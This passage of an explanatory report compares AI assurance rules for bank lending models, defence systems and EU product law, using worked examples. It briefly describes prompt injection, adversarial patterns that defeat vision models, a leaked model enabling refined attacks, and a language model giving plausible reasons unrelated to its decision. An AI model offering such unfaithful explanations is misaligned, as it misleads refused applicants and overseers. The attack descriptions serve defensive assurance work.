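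Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. A correct total can hide errors. Suppose the model predicts that 1% of 4,000 safer borrowers and 10% of 1,000 riskier ones will default, or 140 people in all. If 140 people do default, the total is exactly right. But if 80 of them were in the safer group and 60 in the riskier one, the safer group defaulted at twice the predicted rate, and the bank has probably charged both groups the wrong interest rate.

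Ongoing monitoring repeats these checks as customers, products and markets change. If the results get worse, the bank can rebuild the model or adjust its output, for instance by raising every predicted default rate by a fifth during a recession. Bankers call this adjustment an overlay, but it is unrelated to the sector-specific overlays on generic frameworks.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Standing matters because the review offers little protection if the head of lending can ignore the reviewer. NIST's framework also recommends assessors who did not develop the system, but it puts less weight on their standing.

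Like the car industry's guidance, SR 26-2 leaves each bank to set its own performance thresholds. A bank has more reason to be strict about missed defaults, which lose it money, than about reliable applicants whom the model turns away. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are mostly harms to the bank, such as losses and errors in financial statements. The Joint Research Centre found a similar bias towards organisations' own risks in international AI standards.

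### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The amount of work depends on a model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much business relies on it. A bank may only need to list and monitor an immaterial model. In urgent cases, it can use a model before finishing validation if it considers extra controls, such as limits on use.

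SR 26-2 covers machine learning but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions themselves), which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance applies to a conventional model that predicts an applicant's chance of default, but not to a large language model that makes the same kind of prediction from the same data, even though the bank could compare either model's predictions with outcomes in the same way.

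The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, had argued that the 2011 guidance was still an effective foundation for managing model risk as banks adopted AI, though it wanted clarifications. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. Rapid change would be a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but SR 26-2 prescribes none. The excluded tools are still subject to supervision because, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, general risk management expectations for banks still apply to them.

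The OCC (2026) filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" under September's executive order. The framework lets a bank rate risk by the consequences of failure, the system's power to act and how closely people supervise it, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could therefore be rated riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 would probably not cover that agent, because it excludes fixed-rule software with no statistical or financial theory behind the rules.

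Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework does show banks what an examiner may look at, including rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. In April, the three agencies said they would soon request information on banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

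### Britain and Singapore

The Bank of England's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement that took effect in May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. Its principles cover most of the same topics as the American guidance, including independent validation, but it is more demanding in some respects. A bank has to make a senior manager responsible for its whole model risk management system. SS1/23 also counts programs with qualitative output as models, whereas SR 26-2 covers only those that produce "quantitative estimates". A program that writes a summary of a borrower's finances could therefore count as a model under SS1/23 but not under SR 26-2, even without the exclusion for generative AI.

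The Monetary Authority of Singapore instead drafted guidelines specifically for AI. The draft, which it published for comment in November 2025, covers generative AI and agents and applies to all financial institutions, not only large banks. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and match its controls to the rating. The authority proposed a 12-month transition period.

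CRA says international approaches to model and AI risk are increasingly divergent. A bank operating in all three countries would probably do best to keep one inventory based on the broadest definition and mark which entries are relevant to each supervisor.

### Validating a model that the bank cannot inspect

Banks buy many of their models, and a vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. Under SR 26-2, it is still sound practice to validate the product, internally or through an outside party, although since April supervisors have not enforced this expectation directly. Generic frameworks also cover suppliers, and NIST's includes monitoring the risks of third-party products, but they are less specific about what the buyer has to test. In healthcare and the car industry, the maker produces most of the evidence and an authority or notified body reviews it, while in banking the customer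 does much of this work.

The bank can learn quite a lot without seeing inside the model. It can ask the vendor about the model's design and data, then run the model on its own past borrowers and compare the results with those of a simple in-house model. It can also change one input at a time. If raising a borrower's income raises the predicted risk of default, for example, something is probably wrong.

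Once the bank has made loans, it can count defaults, but this works much better for large banks than for small ones. Suppose the vendor's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, and the true rate among the bank's customers is 2.6%:

| | Bank with 5,000 loans | Bank with 500 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults the model predicts | 100 | 10 |
| Defaults the bank is likely to see | About 130 | About 13 |
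| Chance of at least that many if the model were right | About 0.2% | About 20% |

The larger bank has strong evidence that the model does not suit its customers, while the difference at the smaller bank could easily be due to chance. The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession, so the larger bank would also need to check whether the local economy had changed. Small banks that use the same model could pool their results, though a farm lender's record might be of little use to a city bank.

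A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects thousands of reliable people can still have an excellent record on the loans it approves. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the extra losses.

Large language models make the problem worse if a vendor updates them without telling its customers, because the bank's validation may then apply to a version it no longer uses. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's November framework accounts for this by letting the scope and frequency of validation depend on how often a model changes and how much the bank relies on outside models.

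### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is much older than any AI framework, gives some protection to applicants whom a model turns away. A lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually used, even if they look irrelevant, and the official commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. However, the lender does not have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant.

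This is fairly easy with a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average applicant. Suppose the pass mark is 150:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
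|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 62 | 85 |
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 50 | 52 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 115 | 152 | 187 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is debt (20 points) when compared with people who just passed, but payment history (35 points) when compared with all applicants. A lender that gives two reasons would list both factors under either comparison. If it gave only the top reason, the letter would name a different factor depending on the comparison used, and either letter would be accurate.

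Machine learning models often don't score applicants by adding up points. A model might approve people who have either high debt or a new job, but refuse those who have both. Changing either fact would have reversed the decision, so how much of the refusal is attributed to each depends on the method the lender uses. A large language model asked for its reason could also write a convincing one that had little to do with its decision. A lender that cannot identify the real reasons should not use the model for refusals, however accurate it is.

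NIST's framework includes explaining how a model works, but it gives rejected applicants no right to know why they were rejected. The nearest generic equivalent to the US lending rule is Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions obtain an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The US rule is more specific about what counts as an adequate explanation. However, it covers only individual decisions, so complying with it does not show whether a lender treats groups of applicants alike. That is hard to test because US lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending.

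The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models in April, but this did not change the law on refusals.

### The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

These demands come from financial regulation, whereas the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026, starts from NIST's framework and adapts it to finance. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, a committee of regulators and an industry council developed it together. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes it. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by contributors to the framework, reports that more than 100 financial organisations took part and that NIST played a pivotal role.

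Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary, so the comparison to a new "regulatory sheriff" in FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) is misleading.

The framework keeps NIST's structure and adds 230 control objectives, which are statements of what a firm should do, beneath NIST's 72 outcomes:

| Function | NIST outcomes | Control objectives | Objectives per outcome |
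|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 81 | 4.3 |
| Map | 18 | 47 | 2.6 |
| Measure | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| Manage | 13 | 43 | 3.3 |

Financial guidance therefore adds the most detail on how a firm runs itself, even though NIST's framework already covered that better than it covered pass marks.

Under NIST's outcome Govern 1.1, an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI. The financial guidance adds control objectives to this outcome. The first, GV-1.1.1, extends it to contracts and sector requirements. Under this objective, the firm also writes these duties into its procedures and verifies that it still complies as they change. Another objective, GV-1.1.3, adds audits and impact assessments.

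A reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for every objective. For GV-1.1.1, a lender might have a lawyer check the refusal letters whenever the scoring model changes, and keep a dated record of each check as evidence. An auditor can look for such a record much more easily than for an "understanding" of the law. KPMG cautions that the guide's examples do not guarantee that a firm will satisfy its regulators or auditors.

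This is an improvement, but little of it is specific to finance. A hospital could adopt GV-1.1.1 unchanged, along with the other nine objectives that Illinois Lawyer Now summarises, which cover matters such as privacy, consent and choosing vendors. The framework adds more on Govern 1.6, the inventory of AI systems, where FTI Consulting counts six objectives, from finding tools that staff use without approval to analysing risk across all of a firm's AI.

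The framework already needs updating, too. KPMG lists SR 11-7 among its main references, but supervisors replaced that guidance two months after the Treasury released the framework.

### Small firms and the four stages

The obvious objection is that a small bank cannot manage 230 objectives. In an earlier Treasury report, the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, respondents had already pointed to smaller firms' lack of resources and their dependence on outside providers. The framework's answer is a questionnaire that places a firm in one of four stages of AI adoption, each with its own number of objectives. If each objective took two days to check and document, the work would be:

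| Stage | Use of AI, in brief | Objectives | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | None in critical functions | 21 | 42 |
| Minimal | Low-risk, internal tasks | 126 | 252 |
| Evolving | Wider use that drives some outcomes | 193 | 386 |
| Embedded | Autonomous decisions or critical functions | 230 | 460 |

The staged approach helps firms that hardly use AI. But the next stage takes six times as much work, about a year for one employee. A firm's stage depends on how it uses AI rather than on its size. As FTI Consulting explains, the firm reads the stage descriptions from the most advanced down and stops at the first stage where any of six statements fits. A credit union with 30 employees that buys an automated lending system could therefore end up with all 230 objectives, though SR 26-2 would probably not apply to it.

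FTI Consulting gives the example of a mid-sized bank with a customer chatbot and ChatGPT for its staff. The bank might count as Minimal, but FTI Consulting recommends choosing Evolving because staff may be putting customer data into ChatGPT without the bank's knowledge. KPMG's summary of the stages also suggests the bank is past Minimal, since it describes Minimal firms as having no customer-facing AI. The bank needs at least a rough list of its AI tools before it can answer the questionnaire, although making that list is one of the framework's own tasks.

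Defenders can fairly reply that much of the work is not new. FTI Consulting expects the bank's checks on models and vendors to include some version of the chatbot's controls already. KPMG says firms should weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it. A voluntary framework also lets a small firm skip the parts that don't suit it.

How voluntary the Treasury's guidance remains will depend partly on examiners. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management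 Framework* argues that state regulators look to guidance like the Treasury's for emerging best practice. A small bank would do well to start with the 21 Initial-stage objectives and add those on vendors, since it probably buys most of its AI.

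## What defence guidance adds

Guidance for medical devices, cars and banks aims to prevent injury and loss. Armed forces also buy AI for weapons, whose purpose can be to injure or kill people, so defence guidance has to distinguish harm that a commander lawfully intends from unacceptable harm. The EU AI Act exempts systems solely for military use, and defence ministries largely write their own rules and check their own compliance.

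### Enemies, lawful harm and secrecy

An enemy reduces the value of test results because, unlike the pedestrian in the unusual coat, it tries to avoid detection. By the rule used for the driverless shuttle, 3,000 tests without a miss show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most one vehicle in 1,000. That holds only if the vehicles in the field resemble those in the test. If one camouflage net in a thousand defeats the detector, the enemy has a strong reason to find that net and put it on every tank. The miss rate would then rise from 0.1% to 100% without any change to the software.

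Acceptance criteria are harder to set when some harm is lawful. The law of armed conflict lets forces attack military targets but not civilians, and it forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage depends on the target and the timing, so an error limit that suits one strike could be far too loose for another, even with the same software. Rare targets also make a larger share of alarms false, as rare disease did in the eye screening programme. If 1% of a city's buildings are military and a program is as accurate as the eye classifier, two out of three buildings it flags would not be military, and a false alarm could lead to an air strike.

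Lawyers also have to review new weapons. Britain has joined a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. The lawyers need to know how the weapon behaves in its expected use, so the reliability of their conclusion depends on the quality of the test evidence. They may need to repeat the review if the model is retrained.

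Much of that evidence is secret. Under British rules, a model trained on classified data is classified at the same level or higher. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests, and a supplier may not learn how its product failed.

Finally, a commander may accept a risk because waiting is also dangerous. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a week at a base, and an AI-guided interceptor that could prevent half of those deaths needs six more months of testing. If the interceptor works, waiting means 26 more deaths, but the tests are needed to find out whether it works.

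### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to projects ranging from target recognition to personnel software that uses large language models. It excludes ordinary office tools whose output carries little risk. The ministry calls its chapter on assurance an overlay, but the chapter adds to conventional software assurance, not to a generic AI framework.

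JSP 936 tells projects to use civil standards where possible and military ones for what it calls the "military delta", the difference between civil and military needs. If the army buys a civilian delivery robot, for instance, it has to identify how battlefield conditions, such as smoke and jamming, differ from those the maker designed for, then test how much performance drops. This is a sensible way to build an overlay, because the army can reuse the maker's evidence and focus its own effort on the differences.

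Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that assurance is in place across its AI projects. Each organisation's board must also send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. All of these organisations have appointed their officers, according to UK Defence Journal's report on the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

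Projects have to produce evidence throughout a system's life:

| Stage | What a project must show or record |
|---|---|
| Planning | Steps for meeting the ministry's ethical principles |
| Requirements | Hazards that the AI introduces, and the conditions in which it will operate |
| Data | Where the data came from, with separate sets for training, testing and verification |
| Model | Assumptions, known errors and weaknesses |
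| Verification and validation | Performance across the operating conditions, including edge cases, and safe behaviour outside them |
| Integration | The effects of any differences between the test system and the operational one |
| Use | Acceptable performance, in conditions that still match the approved ones |

Safe behaviour outside the approved conditions is harder to define for a military system than for the shuttle, which could pull over when it started to snow. An enemy can deliberately push a military system out of those conditions, for example with smoke. If a ship's missile defence shuts down whenever that happens, the enemy can turn it off. JSP 936 therefore has projects consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", that is, keep working in some form.

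Like the car industry's guidance, JSP 936 sets no error limits. Projects set their own performance targets and must show, with a level of confidence that matches the risk, that they meet them. Where AI replaces people or older technology, a project may be able to argue that the overall risk is no greater than before. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether the risk has shifted to different people. For example, if human planners send ten convoys in 1,000 down a dangerous road and software sends only five, the software is better overall, but if all five go through the same village, the people there may face more risk than before.

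A project's ethical risk determines who must approve it. The gravest risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers, while the project's own organisation handles moderate and minor ones. However, the rating covers the risk that remains if safeguards work as intended. An intelligence tool might carry a critical risk by itself, but only a moderate one if an analyst checks every result. The organisation could then approve the project before anyone has measured how many errors analysts catch. JSP 936 gives AI in weapons special attention, which should reduce this problem for the most dangerous systems.

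Independent assurance is also weaker than in healthcare, where a notified body can refuse to certify a device. JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects but does not require it. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the document in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply.

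In a 2026 paper, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 and found practical challenges in applying them, according to Pulse Augur, a site that summarises AI research. The Defence AI Centre, part of the ministry, has since published a handbook for practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon considers the handbook an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

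### American rules on weapons and testing

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) treats "appropriate" as a flexible term. The directive distinguishes weapons that engage only targets a person has selected, weapons that select targets themselves while a person supervises and can intervene, and weapons that need no further human involvement once activated.

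A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. That is misleading if it means a person approves each attack, because the directive provides for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

The directive is more specific about evidence. Developers must verify and validate the weapon and test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. This limit is reasonable, because urgency can justify accepting more uncertainty about whether a weapon will work but doesn't affect whether it is lawful.

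A bill that a Senate panel approved would make human judgment easier to check. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, systems would have to let operators intervene or stop them, provide adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. It is far easier to test whether a stop command works, and how quickly, than whether an operator's judgment was "appropriate".

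The Pentagon also has a December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational tests, troops like those who will use the system try it in realistic conditions, and testers independent of the developers judge the results. The office that oversees these tests has had less capacity to do so since May 2025, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its previous size.

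### What changed in 2026

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, added three duties for the Pentagon:

- **Section 1512** requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as tampering with models and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.
- **Section 1513** requires a framework of security requirements for companies that supply AI to the department. It builds on existing rules, including NIST's security publications.
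- **Section 1533** requires a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and to have the department's major AI systems assessed by January 2028.

Section 1513 is the closest of these to a sector overlay because it adds defence requirements to a generic base. Section 1533 could save offices from repeating each other's tests, but a model assessment would still not show how soldiers use the model.

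On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered a new governance policy within 90 days that would be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other federal AI. It also ordered a joint assurance strategy and standard test methods within 120 days, well before the Section 1533 deadline. The agencies may classify the methods, so suppliers and researchers might never see some of them.

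The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is stricter than requiring a system to recognise its limits and stop. No finite set of tests could establish robustness if the definition is taken literally, so the test methods will have to specify which unintended conditions a system must handle.

The White House also expects assurance that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. By contrast, civil sectors usually treat a maker's ability to withdraw a faulty product as a safeguard. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, links the policy to the administration's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its model. He reports that the memorandum orders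 agencies, with limited waivers, to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI.

Directive 3000.09 is changing too, because the memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. Annual reviews should keep the rules closer to the technology, but the rules could change several times while a weapon that takes five years to develop is still in development.

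### Following one claim to its evidence

In April 2025, researchers from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations proposed a way to bring the evidence on one system together. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, start from the claim that a system will do its job under the conditions it was designed for, and that its risks will stay acceptable from design to disposal. The work has three phases:

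1. **Prepare**: developers describe the system, divide the main claim into narrower ones, and decide what evidence each needs and who will review it.
2. **Establish**: they test and improve the system until the relevant people accept the assurance case.
3. **Maintain**: they monitor the system and reassess it at intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

The framework can overlay the department's current processes, so an existing safety report can serve as evidence. It does not set acceptable levels of performance or risk.

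Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate reviews can each pass a system and still miss a danger. Security testers might look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither might ask whether a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously. Since they describe their process only at a high level, an invented version of this robot helps to show how it would work. Suppose it carries ammunition around a depot. The claims might narrow like this:

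1. The robot makes its deliveries without unacceptable risk.
2. It does not hit people.
3. It does not hit people even if an intruder has put up printed patterns that confuse its camera.
4. Under such an attack, it hits a person in fewer than 1% of encounters, a limit that the depot's commander accepted before the tests.

For the last claim, a team of friendly attackers could stage 300 encounters between the robot and moving dummies, using patterns the team designed. If the robot hits none, the result supports the 1% limit with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like the team's. The assurance case should therefore state its assumptions, such as that the enemy has no copy of the robot's vision model. With a copy, an attacker could refine a pattern on a computer for weeks before trying it in the depot.

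If the model leaks, the test results no longer support the claim, although the robot is unchanged. The security office would need to tell the safety board, which might stop the robot or add a laser scanner that detects people without the camera. The scanner would need its own tests. Keeping both kinds of evidence under one claim makes this connection easier to see, which is probably the framework's main advantage over separate reviews.

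### The school strike in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

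The software's role is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web).

Each alleged cause calls for different evidence:

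| Alleged cause | Kind of assurance | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Data | When someone last checked each target against recent information |
| Ignored warnings | System and use | Who received each warning, and whether it could stop a strike |
| Too much reliance on AI | Use | How many planted errors analysts catch in realistic trials |
| A software fault, which Palantir disputes | Model and system | The results of running the same version again on the same inputs |

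Testing the model would do little about outdated intelligence. A model can correctly identify a barracks in an old photograph even if the building has since become a school. Testers would count that as a success unless they also checked the date of the photograph.

The pace of the strikes matters for the allegation about reliance. If each of 1,000 targets needed a half-hour check on the day, the checks would take 500 hours and require about 21 teams working around the clock. Planners can check many targets before a war starts, but earlier checks give less protection against outdated information.

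How well analysts check proposed targets matters as much as how long they have to do it. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Analysts who catch 90% of errors let one through. If months of mostly correct suggestions have made them less careful and they catch only half, they let five through, even though the model is as accurate as before. JSP 936 partly addresses this by recommending that the analysis of training needs consider how users learn when to trust a system, but only a trial with planted errors would measure how many errors analysts catch.

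The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. That may establish who is accountable for a strike, but it does not show that the operator had current information or enough time to check it.

Directive 3000.09, which governs weapon systems, also probably does not cover separate software that proposes targets to people. CSIS argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, it would have to test the missile, the target database and the people who check the database.

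## Where generic and sector requirements conflict

A company that follows both a generic framework and a sector's rules will eventually face requirements that seem incompatible, most of which it can meet with more staff and money. Two requirements contradict each other only if the company cannot possibly satisfy both, as when one rule requires it to publish a test report and another forbids publication. In that case, whoever controls one of the rules has to write an exception. The AI Act, for example, bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, but makes an exception for medical and safety reasons (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*).

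Other conflicts are easier to resolve. When two sets of rules have different thresholds for the same thing, a company can usually meet both by meeting the stricter one. Rules can also duplicate each other, so the company has to prove the same thing twice. Or they can leave a gap, because the bodies that wrote them each left a problem to the other. Companies complain about duplication but have little reason to report a gap, so gaps are probably more common than the public debate suggests.

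European law already deals with one case of duplication. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product that meets certain conditions counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. But MDCG notes that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, so their makers can't use this rule.

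*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out a method for checking a system against the Act and deliberately excludes sector standards such as ISO 14971 and ISO 26262. That scope is reasonable for a generic method, but a device maker that relied on it alone could miss much of the hazard analysis its regulator expects.

### Two meanings of risk

Generic ISO standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the AI Act and ISO 14971 define it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), includes ISO's note that the effect can be positive or negative. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) contrasts the two definitions and explains that the Act's version matches other EU product law and ISO/IEC Guide 51. *The Role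 of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Guide 51 as the root of many product safety standards and notes that in finance, risk may mean uncertainty about returns.

Pellworth's forklift camera shows how much the two definitions can differ. Suppose 200 of its trucks work in cold stores, and 50 people a year step in front of each one. The fogged camera misses one person in five, or 2,000 a year in all. Usually the driver brakes or the person jumps aside, but one miss in 1,000 causes a serious injury. Pellworth's insurer pays all but £25,000 of each claim, and Pellworth makes £10 million a year in profit. The camera also mistakes swinging plastic curtains for people and stops the truck, which annoys customers enough to cost Pellworth £600,000 a year.

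| Hazard | Harm to people | Product safety rating | Loss to Pellworth | Rating by effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses people | Two serious injuries a year | High | 0.5% of profit | Low |
| Truck stops for curtains | None | None | 6% of profit | High |

A manager with only the last column would fix the curtains first.

Pellworth could avoid this result under ISO's definition by making the safety of warehouse workers one of its objectives. The injuries would then get a high rating under either definition. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) separates a risk's consequences for objectives from its impact on individuals, groups and society, which amounts to keeping two columns for each hazard. The conflict is therefore a gap in the company's risk register, and the two columns close it if somebody checks that the company fills in both.

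European drafters have chosen the product safety definition. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope excludes managing risks that organisations face. A company that already keeps a register for ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore have to add to it. The text could still change, because the German public comment period ended only on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

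Even when providers adopt the same definition, they may apply it differently, particularly to rights. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 because of a disability. Each applicant's probability of harm is 0.1%, but for an employer with 10,000 applicants a year, the probability that at least one is harmed is more than 99.99%. Both figures are correct, and the Act doesn't specify which to use. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the method that makes its system look safer, and they argue for considering severity first. The draft standard requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets the provider set the levels, so it may not prevent risk hacking.

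### Four tests of acceptable risk

People who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about when to stop reducing it. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". EU device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which means without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. British health and safety law, and the Ministry of Defence for its own equipment, require a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that test, an organisation can stop only when the cost of the next safeguard is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A bank's board sets a risk appetite, which is the amount of risk the bank is willing to take to pursue its goals.

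Over ten years, Pellworth's trucks would seriously injure 20 people. Suppose it could add three safeguards, one after another:

| Safeguard | Cost | Injuries it prevents | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated lens | £400,000 | 12 | £33,000 |
| Laser scanner | £6 million | 6 | £1 million |
| Second, independent detection system | £40 million | 1 | £40 million |

If Pellworth's risk appetite were 1% of profit, it could leave out all three safeguards, because the injuries cost it only 0.5%. Even the heated lens would cost £400,000 and save only £300,000 in insurance excesses. The British test would require the first two safeguards if preventing a serious injury were worth £250,000 and "grossly disproportionate" meant a cost of more than ten times the benefit. The AI Act's wording, taken literally, would require all three, since all are feasible. So would the device test, unless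 a safeguard made the product so much less useful that the balance of benefit and risk got worse.

Building to the strictest test satisfies the others, but in this example it costs £46.4 million instead of nothing. The AI Act may be less strict than that. Gasiola and colleagues read it as weighing the reduction in risk against the burden on providers, which could excuse Pellworth from the £40 million system. But the phrase in Article 9 mentions only technical feasibility. The Commission must publish guidelines by August 2027 to help makers of regulated products combine the Act with their existing risk management, and it should settle this point in them. Until then, a provider that omits a feasible safeguard should at least record why.

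Choosing the strictest test also doesn't work when reducing one risk increases another. The maker of the eye disease classifier could set it to flag weaker signs, so that it misses fewer cases but sends more healthy people for treatment. Neither setting is stricter overall. The device test handles this best, because it compares benefits and risks across all patients.

### Updating an approved model

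ISO/IEC 42001 requires continual improvement of the management system. This is compatible with device regulation, in which the regulator approves a particular version of a product and expects the maker to keep selling that version. Pellworth could get better at investigating complaints every month and sell the same software for three years. As MDCG points out, device law also requires makers to keep improving their quality management systems, so the two duties have coexisted for years.

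The sectors differ in who decides whether an update is safe:

| | Who accepts the first version | What happens after a significant update |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | A regulator or notified body, for most devices above the lowest risk | The device goes back for assessment, unless an approved change plan covers the update |
| Vehicle, in countries with type approval | The approval authority | The maker checks whether the update affects what the authority approved and, if so, applies to extend the approval |
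| Bank's lending model | The bank | The bank validates the model again, and in urgent cases can use it before finishing |

A company that sells the same model to a bank and a hospital may therefore have customers on different versions for months, so fault reports from one customer may not apply to the other.

An urgent fix that nobody planned for is harder to handle. Suppose attackers find a pattern that makes the eye classifier clear every patient. Retraining takes a week, but the new version might do worse on ordinary photographs, so it needs a new assessment that takes 12 weeks. The maker can withdraw the classifier in the meantime, which meets both its duty to fix the fault and its duty to sell only an approved version. If the programme screens 1,000 people a week and 1% of them have the disease, 130 people would wait longer for a diagnosis over the 13 weeks. A change plan that covered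 retraining against attacks would avoid most of this delay. MDCG expects EU guidance on such plans to build on work that an international forum of device regulators was still doing in June 2025.

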